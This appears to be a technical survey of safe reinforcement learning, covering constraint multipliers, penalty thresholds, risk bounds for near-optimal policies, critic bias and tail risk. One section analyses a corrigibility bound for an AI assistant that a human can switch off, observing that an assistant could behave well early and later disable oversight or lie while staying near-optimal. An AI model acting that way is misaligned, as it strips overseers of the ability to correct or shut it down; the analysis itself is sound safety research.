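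But every policy in this mixture leaves at least one region unmonitored, so an operator who draws one policy and deploys it has an agent that is certain to break a requirement. The guarantee holds across many draws, so it suits a large fleet or a task with many short episodes better than a single long deployment. Lu and colleagues raise the same objection for safety-critical uses, because any one of the stored policies may significantly violate the constraints.

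In principle, the operator could replace the mixture with the single policy that has the mixture's average occupancy measure. For this problem, that is the correct policy, which chooses by coin toss in every state. Computing it requires the visit frequencies of all the stored policies. This is practical for a small tabular problem, but it is harder with neural networks because averaging their weights does not average their behaviour. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe finding a compact network for the average policy as a difficult problem in itself.

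### Feeding the multiplier to the policy

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose a different remedy, which makes the action depend on the multipliers as well as the state. In training, the algorithm samples many combinations of states and multipliers and learns a policy π(s, λ) that maximises the weighted reward for each of them. It doesn't search for the right multiplier. At run time the network stays fixed while the multipliers change. They start at zero, and after every T₀ steps a simple rule updates each one:

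new λᵢ = max(0, λᵢ + η × (required average − achieved average)).

Here η is a step size. A region's multiplier rises while the agent falls short of the region's requirement and falls once the agent exceeds it, so it tracks the accumulated shortfall. In the monitoring problem, while both multipliers are below 1, the agent alternates between the base and the region with the higher multiplier. Once λ₁ passes 1 and exceeds λ₂, the agent stays in R1 until λ₁ falls below 1 or λ₂ overtakes it. Switching between settings of the multipliers produces the right behaviour, which no single setting can do.

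The researchers prove that, with probability one, each run meets every requirement in its long-run average. The expected long-run reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B bounds the difference between a single step's reward and its required average. The proof assumes that some policy exceeds every requirement and that the estimates of the averages are unbiased. In a larger test, an agent moved around a square and had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

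This guarantee is stronger than the mixture's because it covers individual runs. However, it doesn't cover any finite stretch of a run, and an agent may neglect a region for a long time before that region's multiplier grows large enough to correct this. The guarantee therefore suits requirements where the agent can make up a shortfall later, such as time or energy budgets, but not those where a failure is irreversible, such as a robot breaking when it falls off a ledge.

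The theorem also assumes that the policy exactly maximises the weighted reward for every multiplier that comes up, so the network has to solve a family of problems where the original method had to solve one. Part of the guarantee holds without this assumption. If the multipliers start at zero, adding up the updates shows that the average shortfall after K of them is at most λ_K/(ηK). Any run whose multipliers stay bounded therefore meets its requirements on average in the long run, even if its policy is far from optimal. Exact maximisation and the spare room in the constraints together keep the multipliers bounded. If a trained network responds wrongly to large multipliers, perhaps because they were rare in training, the multipliers can grow without limit while the violation continues, though an operator can watch for this growth.

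### When is a single policy enough?

Practitioners often skip both remedies and deploy the last model, and this can work well. In *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024) try to explain why for supervised learning, where a model minimises an average loss while keeping other average losses within limits. They prove that any model minimising the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier nearly matches the constraint values of the ideal solution, without randomisation. If the network can approximate every function in the relevant class to within ν, the bound on the mismatch shrinks with the square root of ν, apart from changes in the multipliers. Larger networks therefore bring the solution closer to satisfying the constraints and make it more accurate.

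A second result allows the minimisation to be inexact, but its bound is larger. It covers only the best multiplier reached during training, not the last.

They trained a small network to predict reoffending while limiting how much its predictions changed with a person's recorded gender or race. The last model and a model drawn at random from the sequence had similar accuracy and constraint values. Richer models reduced the largest violation by up to a factor of ten. But after accuracy had settled, the model still violated at least one constraint in 85% of iterations, so "nearly feasible" here allows small violations.

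Several of the assumptions carry over to reinforcement learning if the occupancy measure replaces the learned function. Reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, so they are convex and smooth. A rich policy network can also approximate any occupancy measure, although Paternain and colleagues' bound on the error in the occupancy measure is 1/(1 − γ) times the error in the policy.

Elenter and colleagues' theorem does not apply to the standard constrained problem, whose objective is linear. The theorem's crucial assumption is that the main objective is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. This gives the ideal problem a single minimiser at each multiplier and so rules out ties. A linear objective has no curvature, and the theorem's bound grows without limit as the curvature goes to zero. The theorem also requires some solution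 to be strictly safer than every minimiser at the optimal multiplier. This fails in the two-action problem, because one of the tied policies never fails and no policy can be safer than that.

*Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias, 2026), the newest general result, identifies the same obstacle. It shows that without convexity, the dual solution determines only an average of constraint values over several near-optimal predictors, not the values for the predictor the algorithm returns. This problem does not arise when the dual function is differentiable, but the warehouse robot's dual function D(λ) is not differentiable at λ = 1,620, where its slope jumps from −0.01 to 0.01 as the best route changes from the ledge to the corridor.

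Adding an entropy bonus to the reward smooths out such kinks. Lu and colleagues use one in their October 2026 method because it gives each multiplier a single optimal policy, which lets them obtain a guarantee for the final policy. In the two-action problem, treated as a single choice, a bonus with temperature 0.01 and a penalty of about 12.2 make failing 10% of the time the only optimal policy. But the penalty then has to be accurate. With a penalty of 11, which would rule out failure without the bonus, the agent chooses failure 27% of the time.

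A lower temperature distorts the reward less but makes the policy more sensitive to errors in the multiplier. Lu and colleagues bound this sensitivity by m/(τ(1 − γ)³), where m is the number of constraints and τ the temperature. With one constraint, τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound allows the constraint value to change by 100 million per unit of multiplier, although the value can never exceed 100. Real problems may be far less sensitive, but this worst-case bound is useful for safety only if the multiplier is accurate to about eight decimal places.

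## How much safety does a nearly optimal policy keep?

Suppose every optimal policy is safe when the penalty p is above a threshold p*. At any such penalty, a policy whose penalised value is within ε of the best has a discounted risk of at most ε/(p − p*). This bound holds for any policy, including one encoded in a neural network. The safety it guarantees depends on ε, which can grow with the penalty and the length of the task.

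### The basic bound

A policy's penalised score is J(π) − pρ(π). Let J_safe be the value of the best safe policy, which never incurs the penalty. No policy scores higher than J_safe at any penalty above p*, and since scores change smoothly with the penalty, none does at p* either. Every policy therefore satisfies

J(π) − p*ρ(π) ≤ J_safe.

Now suppose that training with a penalty p > p* returns a policy within ε of the best score:

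J(π) − pρ(π) ≥ J_safe − ε.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives (p − p*)ρ(π) ≤ ε, so

ρ(π) ≤ ε/(p − p*).

Each unit of discounted risk carries a penalty of p and can add at most p* of extra reward, so it lowers the score by at least p − p*. The proof covers randomised policies and applies in any environment where a threshold p* exists.

The bound is exact for the robot that sorts parcels at the top of a ramp, where p* ≈ 41.2. With p = 100, sorting forever is worth 10 and lunging is worth −32.9. If the robot lunges at the start with probability 1% and otherwise sorts forever, it loses about 0.43 in value and has a discounted risk of 0.73%, which equals the bound, 0.43/(100 − 41.2). No tighter formula in ε, p and p* alone can hold for every problem. For a particular policy, though, the bound may be far higher than the actual risk, because many errors, such as dropping one parcel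 in ten, lose reward without adding risk.

Suppose p* = 100. The table shows the bound on discounted risk for three ways in which ε might depend on the penalty.

| Error in penalised value | p = 200 | p = 1,100 | p = 10,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: ε = 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Proportional to the penalty: ε = 0.01p | 2% | 1.1% | 1.01% |
| Proportional to its square: ε = 0.00005p² | 2% | 6.05% | 51% |

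With a fixed error, the designer can make the bound as small as they like by raising the penalty. With a proportional error, the bound never falls below 1%, and most of the improvement comes by the time the penalty reaches a few times p*. If the error grows with the square of the penalty, the bound is smallest at p = 200, twice the threshold, and any higher penalty weakens the guarantee.

Convergence proofs for deep methods rarely give a value for ε. *CSPO*, for example, guarantees only that training approaches a point where the gradient of a surrogate objective is nearly zero. A policy can have a tiny gradient and still be far from optimal. If the ramp robot's network lunges with probability 0.999999 at p = 100, its policy scores about 43 below the best. But the gradient with respect to its preference for lunging is only about 0.00004, because the robot almost never takes the better action.

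### When the designer allows some risk

A similar bound holds for a single cost limit d. At the optimal multiplier λ*, no policy's Lagrangian exceeds the best constrained value. At a higher multiplier λ, a policy within ε of the highest Lagrangian scores at least the best constrained value minus ε. Subtracting as before gives

C(π) − d ≤ ε/(λ − λ*).

Setting the multiplier above λ* therefore protects against approximation error as well as ties. At λ*, the denominator is zero, so the argument gives no bound.

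With several constraints, the subtraction bounds only a weighted sum of the amounts by which costs exceed their limits, so spare room under one limit can offset a violation of another. Jain, Vaswani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs*, use a one-sided penalty, which subtracts K from the score for each unit of cost above the limit and adds nothing for cost below it. If K exceeds λ* and a policy's score is within ε of the best constrained value, the violation is at most ε/(K − λ*). *Faster Algorithm and Sharper Analysis for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2021) extends this to several constraints. If each constraint's penalty weight exceeds its optimal multiplier by at least m, the violations add up to at most ε/m.

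An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can't maximise this one-sided score directly, because whether a policy exceeds its limit depends on its average cost over all runs, which no reward for individual steps can express. Jain and colleagues use the score to analyse the average of the policies from a primal-dual run, so their guarantee covers that average and not the final policy.

They also show how to choose a large enough weight without knowing the optimal multiplier, λ*. It is at most the reward that the safest policy gives up, divided by that policy's margin, meaning how far its risk is below the limit. For the warehouse robot with a 1% limit on falls, the safest route is the corridor, with a value of 65.6 and a margin of 0.01. No policy is worth more than 98, so λ* is at most (98 − 65.6)/0.01 = 3,240, which is twice its true value. This method fails when the designer allows no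 risk, because no policy can then have a margin.

### Does the error grow with the penalty?

There is a theoretical reason to expect proportional growth. Suppose separate critics estimate reward and cost, each to within e. The algorithm chooses actions by the estimated reward minus λ times the estimated cost, and this combination can be wrong by (1 + λ)e. Jain and colleagues carry the error through to the constraint. If U is the highest multiplier the algorithm may use, critic error adds up to

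e × [(1 + U)/(1 − γ) + U] / (U − λ*)

to their bound on the average violation. As U grows, this term falls towards e × [1/(1 − γ) + 1] and no further. With γ = 0.99 that is 101e, so critics accurate to 0.01 still allow a violation of about 1, on a scale where the total discounted cost can reach 100.

Experiments address the question only indirectly. In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) trained a one-tenth-scale car to race around a track, with a second controller that recovers the car after each crash. Standard training ends the task at a crash, so the critic has to learn that all future reward vanishes there, which adds a hidden penalty to the stated one. Their method counts only the time lost in recovery. With γ = 0.99 and a recovery of 40 steps, or two seconds, a crash would remove about a third of the later value instead of all of it. In simulation, this smaller drop in value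 reduced the critic's error near collisions, and the car learned to drive faster. The result fits the view that steep penalties are harder to learn, although the method changed the objective as well as the size of the drop.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) penalised actions that a safety filter had to correct. The scale of the penalty strongly affected how stably the critic learned, and the effect differed from task to task. A designer therefore can't assume that one growth rate for ε applies to every task.

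*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) tested larger penalties directly. A simulated robot arm, trained with PPO, had to reach a goal past two pillars without observing their size or exact position. Hao raised the collision penalty by a factor of 25 to 50. At a penalty of 10, the collision rate fell from 6.5% to 1.0%, though the drop varied across training runs. If ε had stayed fixed, the bound would have fallen at least 25-fold, but collisions fell only about sixfold. A growing ε would explain the difference, but so would other things. The policy trained with the original penalty may have been well inside its bound, the pillars drift at random, and a collision doesn't end the episode.

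Hao's experiment also shows why small errors matter near obstacles. When the arm is penalized for every step and for touching a pillar, but not for coming close to one, the best route skims the pillar's surface, so a slight deviation causes a collision. Adding a penalty for coming within 8 centimetres of a pillar increased the arm's minimum clearance from 9.6 to 47.9 millimetres and made its path about 19% longer. The larger collision penalties were less effective here, producing such a margin in only one or two of ten training runs.

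### Critics that underestimate cost

Critics also tend to err on the unsafe side, by underestimating cost. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that when the Lagrange multiplier is positive, each policy update favours actions with a low estimated cost, including those whose cost the critic underestimates. These low estimates then become the critic's targets for earlier states, which spreads the bias. A Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic severely underestimated its costs and met its constraints poorly. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies the same bias as the main cause of constraint violations during training, in methods with and without multipliers.

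The bias does more harm in a cost critic than in a reward critic. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that a reward critic can lead to the right policy even if all its values are wrong, provided it ranks the actions correctly. A cost critic's values must also be accurate, because the algorithm compares them with a limit. If the true cost is 30, the limit is 25 and the critic estimates 20, the algorithm lowers the multiplier even though the policy exceeds the limit.

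That paper and *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* replace the estimate with an upper confidence bound. *Don't Trade Off Safety* trains several cost critics and uses the mean of their estimates plus a multiple of the standard deviation. This makes underestimation less likely but rules out some safe policies. It also works only to the extent that the critics' estimates differ where they are wrong. If none of the critics was trained on a fall from the ledge, they may all estimate the risk as zero.

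### Small errors at every step

A policy can be almost perfect at each step and still fail in most long runs. If it takes a fatal action with probability 0.1% per step, it survives 1,000 steps with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%, so it fails in about 63% of runs. To keep failures below 1% of runs, the probability of a fatal action per step must be about a hundred times smaller.

This calculation assumes an independent chance of error at each step, which suits a policy that samples its actions. A deterministic policy in a deterministic environment makes the same mistake whenever it returns to the same state. It may fail every time from some starting points and never from others, so an average over runs can hide which starting points lead to failure.

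Paternain and colleagues prove a general limit on how far such errors can spread. Take two policies and, in each state, add up the absolute differences between their action probabilities. If the total is at most ν in every state, their Lemma 1 shows that the absolute differences between the two occupancy measures add up to at most

ν/(1 − γ).

In the proof, each step adds at most ν to the difference between the policies, so the total by step t is at most (t + 1)ν. Averaging this bound with the discount weights (1 − γ)γᵗ gives ν/(1 − γ).

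For the policy that makes a fatal error 0.1% of the time, ν = 0.002, because the fatal action gains 0.001 in probability and the safe one loses 0.001. With γ = 0.99, the lemma limits the total difference in occupancy to 0.2, so at most 10% of discounted time moves to other states and actions. The true figure is about 9.1%, close to the lemma's limit.

The effect on value has a second factor of 1/(1 − γ), because a policy's value is its average reward under the occupancy measure divided by 1 − γ. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step until it makes the fatal error and nothing afterwards. Its value is 100 without errors and about 90.9 with them.

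### What do the duality theorems bound?

Paternain and colleagues use this lemma to study constrained problems in which a neural network represents the policy. Their Theorem 2 assumes that the network can match any policy to within ν. It states that the best value of the dual problem then falls below the true constrained optimum by at most

(B₀ + ΛB) × ν/(1 − γ),

where B₀ and B bound the size of the reward and of the constraint signals, and Λ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for a slightly stricter version of the problem. If no policy can meet the stricter limits, Λ is infinite and the bound is empty.

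The proof mistakenly calculates values from occupancy measures without dividing by 1 − γ, so the factor in the theorem should be ν/(1 − γ)². If the previous example's agent has a network that can't reduce the probability of the fatal error below 0.1%, and no constraint is active, the printed formula allows a loss of 0.2 in value, but the agent loses 9.1. The corrected formula allows a loss of 20. The qualitative conclusion still holds, since a better network narrows the gap, but with γ = 0.99 the network needs to be a hundred times more accurate than the printed theorem implies.

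Theorem 3 adds the error from training. It assumes that, for every multiplier, the reinforcement learning algorithm finds a policy whose Lagrangian is within δ of the best the network can achieve. The algorithm then adjusts the multipliers with step size η. After at most ‖λ₀ − λ*‖²/(2ηκ) rounds, the dual value is no more than ηG/2 + δ + κ above the constrained optimum. Here κ is a tolerance the designer chooses, and G bounds the squared size of the constraint values. The lower limit is the same as in Theorem 2.

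These constants can require small steps and many rounds. With one constraint whose signal is at most 1 per step, a limit of zero and γ = 0.99, G is 10,000. Keeping ηG/2 below 1 requires a step size below 0.0002. If the optimal multiplier is 10 and κ = 1, the theorem allows for up to 250,000 rounds, each training a policy almost to optimality. Practical methods take only a few gradient steps per round, so the assumption about δ may fail.

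Paternain and colleagues tested the theory on a grid where an agent had to reach a goal by one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. When they solved each round exactly with a shortest-path algorithm, the duality gap effectively vanished. When they took a single policy-gradient step per round, the gap shrank more slowly, but the agent still learned to take the safe bridge. Coarser policies, which had to treat groups of neighbouring squares alike, left larger gaps, and the coarsest never learned to reach the goal.

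Neither theorem bounds how far the returned policy violates its constraints. A nearly correct dual value means only that the multiplier is nearly as good as the best one. Even with the best multiplier and no training error, unsafe policies can tie with safe ones, as they do in the two-action problem. If the final multiplier λ were known to exceed λ* by some margin, the violation would be at most ε/(λ − λ*), but the algorithm in Theorem 3 is designed to find λ* itself.

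### A bound for learned safety objectives

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) bounds the probability of a safety violation when both the objective and the planning are imperfect. The setting is a game between an AI assistant and a human who can switch it off. In each round the assistant can act at once, wait for approval or shut itself down. Its utility is a weighted sum of scores for waiting, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights α₁ to α₅ decrease steeply enough that no gain on the task can compensate for a violation of any of the first four.

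For a single round, let Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ be the least utility that the assistant gains by waiting instead of acting or shutting down, by telling the truth instead of lying, and by avoiding an irreversible effect. Suppose the learned utility is within ε_m of the true one for every possible history, and the assistant's expected utility is within ε_c of the best. Nayebi's Theorem 2 then gives

P(violation) ≤ (ε_c + 4ε_m) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃).

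Each term has the same form as ε/(p − p*), with the margin Δ in place of p − p*, and for the same reason. Each unit of probability that the assistant puts on a violation lowers its expected return by at least Δ, so a nearly optimal assistant can't put much probability on violations.

If the weights are 16, 12, 8, 4 and 1, the task score is between −1 and 1, and the impact score is 0 or −1, then the margins are 10, 10 and 2, and their reciprocals add up to 0.7. If the assistant learns each score to within 0.01, the weighted sum can be wrong by 0.41. Even with perfect planning, the bound on the probability is then 4 × 0.41 × 0.7 ≈ 1.15, which is useless because it exceeds 1. Learning each score to within 0.001 lowers the bound to about 11%.

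Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't help, because the errors grow along with the margins, just as they do when ε is proportional to the penalty. Choosing better weights helps somewhat. If the task has almost no weight, the best weights give a bound of about 54% for errors of 0.01. A tighter proof, which measures the planner's shortfall on the learned utility, could replace 4ε_m with 2ε_m, which would halve these figures.

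The theorem's condition on ε_m requires the error to be small for every history, which is stricter than learning scores to a given mean-squared error, as the paper's abstract describes. A network can have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong about a rare situation, such as one in which disabling the off switch looks harmless. Searching for high utility may lead a planner to these errors.

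Theorem 3 extends the bound to T rounds, but the result is much weaker. Changing one action can affect every later round, so each margin must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest utility possible in a round. Nayebi states that suitable weights exist for γ below 1/3 when the impact score is 0 or −1, but that calculation raises α₄ without raising the three weights that must stay above it. Since M is more than four times α₄ and Δ₃ is at most α₄, the condition requires γ < 1/9. For larger discount factors, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards. But clipping also shrinks the margins, and once γ reaches 1/2, well below the values near 0.99 commonly used in reinforcement learning, no margin within a round can outweigh the possible effect on later rounds.

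Even where the condition holds, the bound multiplies the error by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹. With γ below 1/9, this factor exceeds 400 million after ten rounds, so the guarantee is useless for any plausible learning error. The factor grows so fast because a violation in round t lowers the assistant's total utility by only about γᵗ times as much as one in the first round. An assistant can therefore behave well at first, commit a serious violation later and still have a total utility within ε of the best possible. The theorem also guarantees a net benefit to the human, but under a condition that can hold only if the total error is zero.

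## What changes when the environment is random?

In a random environment, every policy may carry some risk of failure, and no penalty can remove it. "Safe" must then have a weaker meaning, either the least risk that any policy can achieve or a risk below a chosen limit. In a finite problem, a large enough penalty still makes every optimal policy a least-risk policy. But the necessary penalty can grow without bound as the agent's actions have less effect on whether it fails.

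### When zero risk is out of reach

Suppose the robot that sorts parcels at the top of a ramp has a 0.1% chance of slipping onto the ramp at each step, whatever it does. No state is then safe forever, so the viability kernel is empty. The robot fails in about 9.5% of 100-step runs. Since every policy is certain to fail eventually, a designer comparing policies has to fix a time horizon, discount late failures or consider only tasks that end.

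*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) treats perfect safety as impractical to guarantee when the dynamics are unknown. It requires only that the whole trajectory over a fixed horizon of K steps be safe with high probability.

*Safety-Polarized and Prioritized Reinforcement Learning*, by Fan, Zhang and colleagues, presents MaxSafe, a method that first minimises the probability of being unsafe and then maximises reward among the safest policies. This rule gives up any amount of reward for any reduction in risk. If the ledge is worth 98 with a 2% risk of a fall and another route is worth 1 with a 1.99% risk, the other route is optimal under this rule. A limit on risk avoids this, but brings back the ties between safe and unsafe policies at the optimal multiplier.

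A designer can also leave out the task reward. *RECREG* (2026) proves that a policy that is optimal for an objective counting only failures is maximally safe, provided some policy has a nonzero probability of staying safe. Because this objective doesn't reward doing the task, the resulting policy is more useful as a backup for another policy.

### The Minmax penalty

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) study tasks that end in either a safe or an unsafe final state. They keep the task reward and look for a penalty that makes the optimal policy a least-risk policy. They define the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that does this whatever the task rewards are.

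The bound on this penalty uses two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the longest expected time that any policy takes to finish the task, leaving out policies that might never finish. The controllability C is the smallest difference in failure probability between two policies. If rewards lie between R_min and R_max, a range that includes zero, then a penalty above

(R_max − R_min) × D/C

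is enough. Leaving aside the penalty, every policy's expected total reward lies between R_min × D and R_max × D, so a riskier policy can gain at most (R_max − R_min) × D. It also fails more often by at least C, which costs at least p × C. Above the bound, the loss exceeds the gain. This argument needs undiscounted rewards, because discounting would shrink the penalty for late failures.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chain of states. In a simple variant, a robot starts with a pit one step to its left and a safe goal two steps to its right. Each step gives a reward of −1, except that entering the pit gives −p. At the start, the robot slips with probability q, which means it moves left or right at random instead of following its own choice. Once it has moved right, it always reaches the goal.

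Heading right leads to the pit with probability q/2, and heading left with probability 1 − q/2. So C = 1 − q, and D, the expected time when heading right, is 2 − q/2.

| Slip probability | Least possible risk | Penalty from the formula | Lowest sufficient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 2.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 45% | 15.5 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 49.5% | 150.5 | 2 |

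The formula grows without bound as q approaches 1, but the robot never needs a penalty above 2. Heading right is worth (p − 2)(1 − q) more than heading left, so slips shrink the advantage without changing its sign. (At exactly 2, the two choices tie.)

In other problems, the required penalty does grow with q. If choosing right uses one extra unit of energy even when the robot slips, the penalty must exceed 2 + 1/(1 − q), which is 102 at q = 0.99. The penalty must be this large because the robot spends the extra energy every time it chooses right, but that choice rarely affects the outcome.

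When caution is a matter of degree, there may be no finite penalty large enough to make the optimal policy minimize the risk of failure. Suppose a robot chooses a level of care x between 0 and 1, which reduces its reward by x and gives a failure probability of 0.02 + 0.01(1 − x)². If the penalty for failure, p, is above 50, the best choice is x = 1 − 50/p, so the robot does not take full care at any finite penalty. Its risk of failure is still only 25/p² higher than with full care, or 0.0025 percentage points higher at p = 1,000.

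### Testing the theorem

The controllability C is zero whenever two different policies carry equal risk, and the formula then divides by zero. This is common, and happens even in a deterministic grid with two safe routes to the goal. Counting only pairs of policies with different risks solves the problem for deterministic policies in a finite problem. Randomised policies must be excluded, because mixing two policies in slightly different proportions gives risks that are arbitrarily close together.

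The 2023 version of the paper also included the converse claim that the optimal policy is unsafe for any penalty below the bound, whatever the task rewards are. This is false when the safe route also gives the most reward. If the pit and the goal in the chain are swapped, so that the goal is one step away and the pit is two, and q = 0, the formula still gives a bound of 2. But with a penalty of 1, heading for the goal is worth −1 and heading for the pit is worth −2, so the optimal policy is safe. The proof drops a minus sign. It assumes that the optimal policy is the safer one, which makes the difference in risk negative, but then replaces that difference with a positive bound.

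The later versions make weaker claims. In 2024, Nangue Tasse and colleagues replaced the exact threshold with lower and upper bounds on the Minmax penalty and stated that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The 2024 definition requires one penalty that works for every task, so a smaller penalty must fail for some tasks but not necessarily all, which is consistent with the example above.

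The latest version, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), turns to a practical rule, and its abstract claims no exact threshold. The agent tracks its lowest and highest estimated state values and uses the difference as the penalty for unsafe transitions. This adds no settings to tune and works with any base algorithm. As stated, though, the rule can keep raising its own penalty. One step before the bottom of the ramp, failure is certain and the state is worth −p. Sorting parcels is worth 10, so with an exact critic the difference is at least p + 10 for any p, and each update would raise the penalty further. The final penalty could then depend on how long training lasted.

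Where a finite threshold p* does exist, the previous section's bound on nearly optimal policies carries over to excess risk. A policy within ε of the best score at a higher penalty p has a failure probability at most

ε/(p − p*)

above the minimum. When the agent has little control, this guarantee is weak. If ε is 1% of the penalty, the bound stays above one percentage point, which at a slip probability of 0.99 is the whole difference in risk between heading for the goal and heading for the pit. The bound then permits either.

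### Experiments with slips

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested a learned penalty in two environments at slip probabilities of 0, 0.25 and 0.5. In the Lava Gridworld, an agent starts next to lava and has to reach a goal without entering the lava. It trained for about 100,000 episodes using Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for every state and action in a table. Without slips, a relatively small penalty was enough to consistently minimise failures. With more slips, the agent learned a larger penalty and a longer route, and it failed more often.

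Some of those failures were unavoidable. If a slip is equally likely to move the agent in any of four directions, one of which leads into the lava, the first step alone carries a 6.25% risk of failure at a slip probability of 0.25 and a 12.5% risk at 0.5. The paper plots failure rates as learning curves but does not compare them with the lowest achievable rate, which can be calculated exactly for a grid. The results therefore show that the penalty responds to noise in the right direction, but they do not show how close the learned policy came to the lowest achievable risk.

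The Pillar environment is a continuous navigation task from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. The researchers added the learned penalty to TRPO, a deep policy-gradient algorithm, and found that slips had little effect on either the failure rate or the return. They attribute this to the simple arrangement of the hazard. A single random action may also move the robot only slightly in a continuous task, whereas in the grid it moves the agent a whole square. In a harder Safety Gym task, the same method failed less often than three standard algorithms.

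The number of runs is uncertain. The 2023 paper reports ten runs for some experiments and five for others, but the instructions in geraudnt's code repository, *rosarl*, list only three random seeds (0, 10 and 20) for the paper's experiments. Three runs would be a small sample for comparing failure rates between noise levels.

### Randomness in the policy itself

An agent can also bring randomness into a deterministic environment. An entropy bonus, as in soft actor-critic, makes the optimal policy choose each action a in state s with probability proportional to

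exp(q(s, a)/α).

Here α is the temperature (the weight on entropy), and q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, including future entropy bonuses. An exponential is never zero, so no finite penalty makes this policy exactly safe.

In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani and colleagues call a policy δ-safe if it gives each fatal action a probability of at most δ in every state of the viability kernel. For any δ above zero, a large enough penalty ensures δ-safety. It also brings the policy's probabilities for safe actions as close as desired to those of the best policy that never takes a fatal action.

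This kind of risk falls quickly as the penalty rises. For the ramp robot, each extra unit of penalty lowers the value of lunging by 0.729, so the penalty must rise by about 3.2α to cut the probability of a lunge tenfold, where α is the temperature. That is 3.2 units at a temperature of 1 and 32 units at a temperature of 10. Raising the penalty does not reduce the probability of a slip that the robot cannot influence.

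The limit δ applies to each fatal action at each step, so even a tiny δ can allow a high risk over a long run.

The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics, but Massiani and colleagues also found that an entropy bonus helps against noise. On a grid with four moves, only three are safe next to a cliff, so a safe policy's entropy there is at most ln 3 ≈ 1.10, compared with ln 4 ≈ 1.39 farther away. The bonus therefore rewards the agent for keeping its distance from the cliff.

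To test this, they trained soft actor-critic without noise and then added random disturbances to the policy's most probable action, running 100 episodes for each temperature. One task was to balance a pendulum without letting it tip past 90°. The reward pulled it towards a 40° lean that it could not hold. Policies trained at higher temperatures stayed closer to upright and withstood stronger disturbances. A one-legged hopping robot also became more robust at higher temperatures, but it moved more slowly, and some training runs produced a robot that stood still.

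Massiani and colleagues do not prove how much noise a given temperature protects against, so the evidence for robustness is experimental.

### An average can hide a tail

Many experiments in safe reinforcement learning limit the expected cost per episode, often to 25. A policy meets that limit if half its episodes have a cost of 0 and half have a cost of 50. The table compares it with two other policies that have the same average.

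| Cost per episode | Average | Episodes above 25 | Average of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 25 | 25 | 0% | 25 |
| 0 or 50, equally often | 25 | 50% | 50 |
| 0 in 95% of episodes, 500 in 5% | 25 | 5% | 250 |

Any of these policies could be optimal under a limit on average cost, so even perfect training would not control how bad the worst episodes are. The third policy does better than the second under a limit on how often the cost exceeds 25, although its worst episodes are ten times as bad. The second does better under a limit on conditional value at risk, which here is the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes. Only the first policy keeps the cost of every episode within 25, as methods such as Sauté RL aim to do.

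A limit on average cost still restricts the tail a little. If costs are never negative, the share of episodes costing 50 or more can't exceed the average cost divided by 50 (Markov's inequality). A limit of 25 therefore allows up to half the episodes to cost that much. To guarantee a share of at most 1% this way, the designer would have to lower the limit to 0.5, which could rule out many policies whose tails are acceptable.

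### Limits on the probability of failure

*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) requires a probability of at least 1 − δ that the agent stays in the safe set at every step of the run. It compares this with the more usual constraint on the average share of time that the agent spends in the safe set.

If runs last 100 steps and δ = 1%, a policy that spends exactly one step of every run in an unsafe state is safe 99% of the time on average, yet it violates the constraint in every run. Guaranteeing the probability limit requires the policy to be safe at least 99.99% of the time on average, which caps the expected number of unsafe steps per run at 0.01 and therefore the probability of a violation at 1%.

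The stricter average limit is sufficient but not necessary. If a policy fails in 1% of runs and stays unsafe for 50 steps each time, it satisfies the probability limit but is unsafe 0.5% of the time, fifty times more than the average limit allows. Chen and colleagues bound the reward that a designer can lose by using the average limit. With runs of T + 1 steps, the loss is at most

λ̂ × δ × T/(T + 1),

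where λ̂ is the optimal multiplier for the average limit. With λ̂ = 500, δ = 1% and 100 steps, this is about 5. The bound assumes that the network can represent every policy. It is loose when safety is hard to achieve, because the multiplier is then large.

The same expression bounds the duality gap of the problem with the probability limit. The proof that the gap is zero for expected costs does not apply here, because the probability of a fully safe run is not a sum of per-step costs. But if failure ends the run, or if the state records whether a failure has happened, the probability of failure becomes an ordinary expected cost, with a cost of 1 at the first failure. If runs have a fixed length, the state must also include the time. The gap is then zero under the usual conditions, though safe and unsafe policies can still tie.

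Even with a known model, an exactly optimal policy can be hard to compute. McMahan's *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives an efficient algorithm that loses no reward compared with the best feasible policy but may exceed the limit by up to ε. The algorithm handles limits that must hold with certainty, with a given probability or on average. Matching lower bounds show that no efficient algorithm can give a better guarantee for such a broad class of problems unless P = NP. So for some of these problems, a theorem about the exact optimum describes a policy that no efficient general algorithm is likely to find.

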